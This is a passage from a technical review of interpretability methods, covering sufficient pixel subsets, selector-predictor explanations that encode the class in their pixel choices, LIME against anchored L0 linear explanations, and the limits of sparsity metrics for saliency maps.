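Their theorem generalizes this to inputs in random order. It limits the total variation to 2, so the mask must be a single unbroken stretch. With $d$ inputs and a classifier score margin of at least $\gamma$, a stretch of length around $\log(d)/\gamma^2$ is very unlikely to support the wrong class, wherever it lies. Shorter stretches have no such guarantee. In the example, a mask limited to one input could pick −2. So a strong L1 penalty can undo the benefit of limiting total variation by making the mask too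 short.

Completeness and soundness scores don't measure coverage. A map that shows only the front wheel of a bicycle gets a perfect score on each for the label "bicycle", because the class score is 1 with either the front wheel alone or both wheels.

### Few pixels, full confidence

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, took sparsity close to its limit. They looked for sufficient input subsets, which are minimal sets of pixels $S$ with

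$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau,$$

where the average pixel value replaces everything outside $S$ and $\tau$ is a confidence threshold such as 0.99. The search starts from the full image and repeatedly masks the pixel whose loss lowers the confidence least. The result is much like a preservation mask with an L0 penalty and no smoothness term. For large photographs, they used gradients to choose many pixels to mask at once.

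On CIFAR-10, the subsets averaged less than 5% of the image, or about 50 pixels. A ResNet20 classified test images reduced to their top 5% of pixels with 92.48% accuracy, almost the same as its 92.52% on full images. With a random 5%, it did no better than chance. Four people who saw 100 of the reduced images named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. An ImageNet classifier could reach 90% confidence from 9% of the pixels on average, and these pixels often lay outside the object, as in one image of a traffic light where the subset consisted of sky.

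A reader could blame the explanation for this. The search selects whatever keeps the network's confidence high, using images unlike any in the training data, so it may find accidental patterns, as the early deletion masks did. The subsets also transfer poorly between networks, which fits this view. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained separately, reached only 25.8% on them.

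Carter and colleagues attributed the small subsets to the models and their training data. New networks trained only on images reduced to those subsets reached 92.5 to 95.0% accuracy on reduced test images, compared with 50 to 54% for networks trained on random pixels, so they concluded that the subsets contain real statistical signals. The subsets were also smaller for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones, even though lower confidence should have made them larger. When the researchers deleted a random fifth of the pixels during training and testing, the subsets grew, and accuracy on corrupted images rose by 5 to 6 percentage points.

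A sufficient subset shows that the network is confident when it sees only those pixels, but not that it relied only on them in the full photograph. The front wheel and the rear wheel are each a sufficient subset for the bicycle. On CIFAR-10, two search procedures likewise found equally sufficient subsets in different parts of the image. For the ResNet20, one procedure's subsets clustered along the bottom border because of the way it broke ties.

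So the networks probably respond to patterns that mean nothing to people, while the location of a given subset depends partly on the search. Carter and colleagues warn that an explanation method biased towards what people expect to see could hide such behaviour. That is a reason to be wary of smoothness penalties, even though the soundness results favour them. Carter and colleagues searched only for subsets that support the class the network predicted, and repeating the search for other classes would help to settle the matter. If equally small subsets could make the network confident of almost any class, they would reveal little about why it chose this one.

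### Choices that carry the answer

The retraining test has another weakness, because the choice of pixels can itself give away the answer. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied methods that train two networks together. A selector sees the whole input and chooses a few features, and a predictor tries to name the class from those features alone. With $s$ as the list of selected features and $x_s$ as the input with everything else hidden, training maximizes

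$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x_s) - \lambda\|s\|_0\big].$$

The method INVASE uses this L0 penalty, while L2X sets a budget for the number of features.

When Jethani and colleagues trained L2X on handwritten digits and allowed it to select only one pixel per image, the predictor reached 96.0% accuracy. The value of a single pixel isn't enough to identify a digit that reliably. The selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the result in the pixel's position, for example by choosing one position for every 3 and another for every 7.

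They proved that encoding the class in the choice of pixels is the best strategy under an L0 penalty. If the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes, the optimal selector picks at most one feature per input. Nine pixel positions and the empty selection are enough to encode ten digits. The sparsity penalty makes the problem worse, because encoding the class takes fewer pixels than showing the real evidence for it.

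A second theorem concerns features that determine which other features matter. In patients with chest pain, an abnormal troponin level indicates heart injury, so a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. The selector can pick the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others, and the predictor can infer from the choice which rule to apply. The troponin level then never appears in the explanation, although it matters for every patient.

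In three artificial datasets with such a feature, the methods that train both networks together selected it for only 24 to 62% of the examples.

The remedy is to train the predictor separately. Jethani and colleagues hide each feature at random with probability one half and train a network to predict the class from the rest. Since this network isn't trained on the selector's choices, it can't learn a code from them. They call it EVAL-X when they use it to test other methods' selections, and they also use it to train a new selector called REAL-X. In their results for handwritten digits, the gap between the columns shows how much each method relied on encoding.

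| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X selected the controlling feature every time in the artificial datasets, but up to 10.7% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with at most 3.1% for INVASE. When two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 chest X-rays, REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best.

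EVAL-X is less reliable for very small explanations. Hiding half of a digit's 784 pixels at random leaves about 392, so training almost never includes a nearly empty image. The network can't have learned much about single pixels, which may explain some of the drop to 11.4%. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with separate models for each set of features and found similar results, but this comparison is practical only for inputs with few features.

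*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) found another gap. It describes "explanations" of film reviews made of words typical of the predicted label, chosen using no other information from the model. With ten words each, these explanations scored 83.7% on the EVAL-X accuracy measure, above the cutoff for detecting encoding. The test does not reject them because typical words are real evidence about the label, but the words don't show how the model reached its prediction.

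Encoding also casts doubt on Carter and colleagues' retraining test. A trained network selected the pixels using the whole image, so their positions may have encoded its prediction. The new ResNet20 networks scored 92.49% on reduced test images and 70.58% on corrupted ones, while the original scored 92.48% and 70.65%. This close match is expected if the new networks learned to recover the original's prediction from the pixel positions, but real evidence in the pixels could also produce it.

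### LIME and sparse linear explanations

For tabular data, researchers often explain a prediction with a short weighted list of features. The best-known method is LIME, which *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) discusses as a way to explain any model without looking inside it. LIME varies the input, records the model's outputs and fits a linear model to them, giving more weight to variations closer to the original. It selects a set number of features with the LASSO, which applies an L1 penalty.

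In September 2026, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) compared LIME with linear explanations $w$ that have an explicit L0 budget. They code each feature as +1 or −1 and require

$$w\cdot x = f(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \|w\|_0 \le k.$$

The first condition, anchoring, is a form of the sum property. It guarantees that the explanation matches the model's output for the case being explained.

They measure two kinds of error over random neighbours $z$ of the input:

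$$\text{fidelity error} = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\tfrac14\big(w\cdot z - f(z)\big)^2\Big], \qquad \text{relevance error} = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\tfrac14\big(f(z) - f(x)\big)^2 \;\Big|\; w\cdot z = w\cdot x\Big].$$

Fidelity error is low if the linear formula predicts the model's output across the neighbourhood. Relevance error is the share of neighbours that meet the same conditions in the explanation as the original but get a different decision from the model. Suppose a bank's model approves a loan, and the explanation uses conditions on the applicant's income and debt. If the model refuses 2% of the similar applicants who meet those conditions, the relevance error is 0.02.

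In the bicycle example, leaving a wheel out of the explanation raises the fidelity error but not the relevance error. Let the output be +1 if either wheel is present and −1 otherwise, and let each wheel change in 27% of the neighbours. The explanation (1, 0), which mentions only the front wheel, has a relevance error of zero because every neighbour with a front wheel is still a bicycle. Its fidelity error is 0.20 because it is wrong for neighbours with only a rear wheel. The explanation (0.5, 0.5), which includes both wheels, also has a relevance error of zero, but its fidelity error is only 0.10.

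Koriche and colleagues explained neural networks on 16 tabular datasets, with five features per explanation and ten cases per dataset. These are some of the average errors:

| Dataset | Fidelity error, L0 budget | Fidelity error, LIME | Relevance error, L0 budget | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 0.107 | 0.108 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
| COMPAS | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
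| Adult | 0.152 | 0.144 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 0.227 | 0.190 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Cancer Drug Response | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME had the lower fidelity error on most datasets, but its relevance error was higher on 15 of the 16 and tied on the other. The errors often varied between cases by as much as their average, so the consistency across datasets is more convincing than the result on any single dataset.

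Anchoring explains this result. An anchored explanation reproduces the model's output for the explained case, which LIME's formula didn't do in any of the 160 tasks. In seven of the 80 classification tasks it was off by more than 1, on a scale from −1 to 1. LIME's advantage in fidelity tended to grow with this error (correlation 0.92). Koriche and colleagues proved that an anchored explanation's relevance error is at most $(1 + e^{-\sigma})^k$ times its fidelity error, where a larger $\sigma$ means closer neighbours. That factor was 4.79 in this experiment, and LIME's relevance error was more than 4.79 times its fidelity error on the dataset with the most features.

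The two methods also differ in anchoring, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing L0 or L1. Koriche and colleagues also tried an anchored version that limited the L1 norm to 5 instead of limiting the number of features to five. It used between 13 and about 1,400 features, depending on the dataset. That limit was very loose and probably had little effect, because the outputs never exceed 1 in size, so an anchored explanation can have an L1 norm of 1 or less.

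Even the anchored explanations left out much that affected the prediction. On Nomao, more than a fifth of the neighbours that matched the original on all five features in the explanation got a different prediction. In tests on four datasets, the relevance error fell steadily as Koriche and colleagues raised the feature budget from one to eight.

### Sharper scores in the same order

Measures of sparsity can't detect missing evidence, and they can rise without any change in the explanation's content. For example, cubing the scores (4, 2, 1, 0.5) gives (64, 8, 1, 0.125), which raises the Gini index from 0.383 to 0.679, close to the maximum of 0.75 for four pixels. The order of the pixels and the insertion and deletion results stay the same. A paper could therefore report much sparser maps, with no loss on either test, just by cubing the scores.

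In 2022, Gomez and colleagues proposed a measure that does use the sizes of the scores. They delete parts of the image in order and correlate each part's score with the drop in the class score that removing it causes. If the drops were proportional to 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, the original map would have a correlation of 1 and the cubed map 0.95, so even this measure would barely change. On a bird classifier, the correlations for six kinds of map were between 0.31 and 0.57. When they restored parts of a blurred image instead, all six correlations were slightly negative.

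Redundant evidence can also make the deletion and insertion correlations disagree. For the map that shows only the front wheel, deleting that wheel doesn't change the score, but deleting the rear wheel afterwards removes all of it. The deletion correlation is −1, while the insertion correlation is +1.

Measuring focus and faithfulness together at least shows when they diverge. In a 2025 pruning study by Suwal and colleagues, the two peaked at different levels of pruning. By the time integrated gradients were most faithful, their maps had already become noisier again. Accuracy did not reveal the change, since it was still 83.99% with 70% of the weights removed, compared with 84.15% originally. By that point, most of the visual concepts the researchers extracted for the class "parachute" mixed the canopy with unrelated textures or had nothing to do with it.

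In *Smaller is Better*, a companion study on traffic signs, Suwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) found an even weaker link. Pruning networks after training changed the Gini index of their maps by no more than 0.01, but the maps looked clearer to the researchers, and on the American signs accuracy fell faster when they removed the highest-scoring pixels. Pruning before training lowered the index on the American signs by 0.04 to 0.25, and most of these networks also lost accuracy faster in the pixel-removal test. Weak adversarial training lowered the index on the same signs by 0.03 to 0.05, which it did not do in most of the experiments on other images.

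The networks may differ in how much their accuracy falls when pixels are missing, as in Bhusal and colleagues' removal test. Removing random pixels from both networks' inputs would show how much of the faster fall in accuracy comes from the maps.
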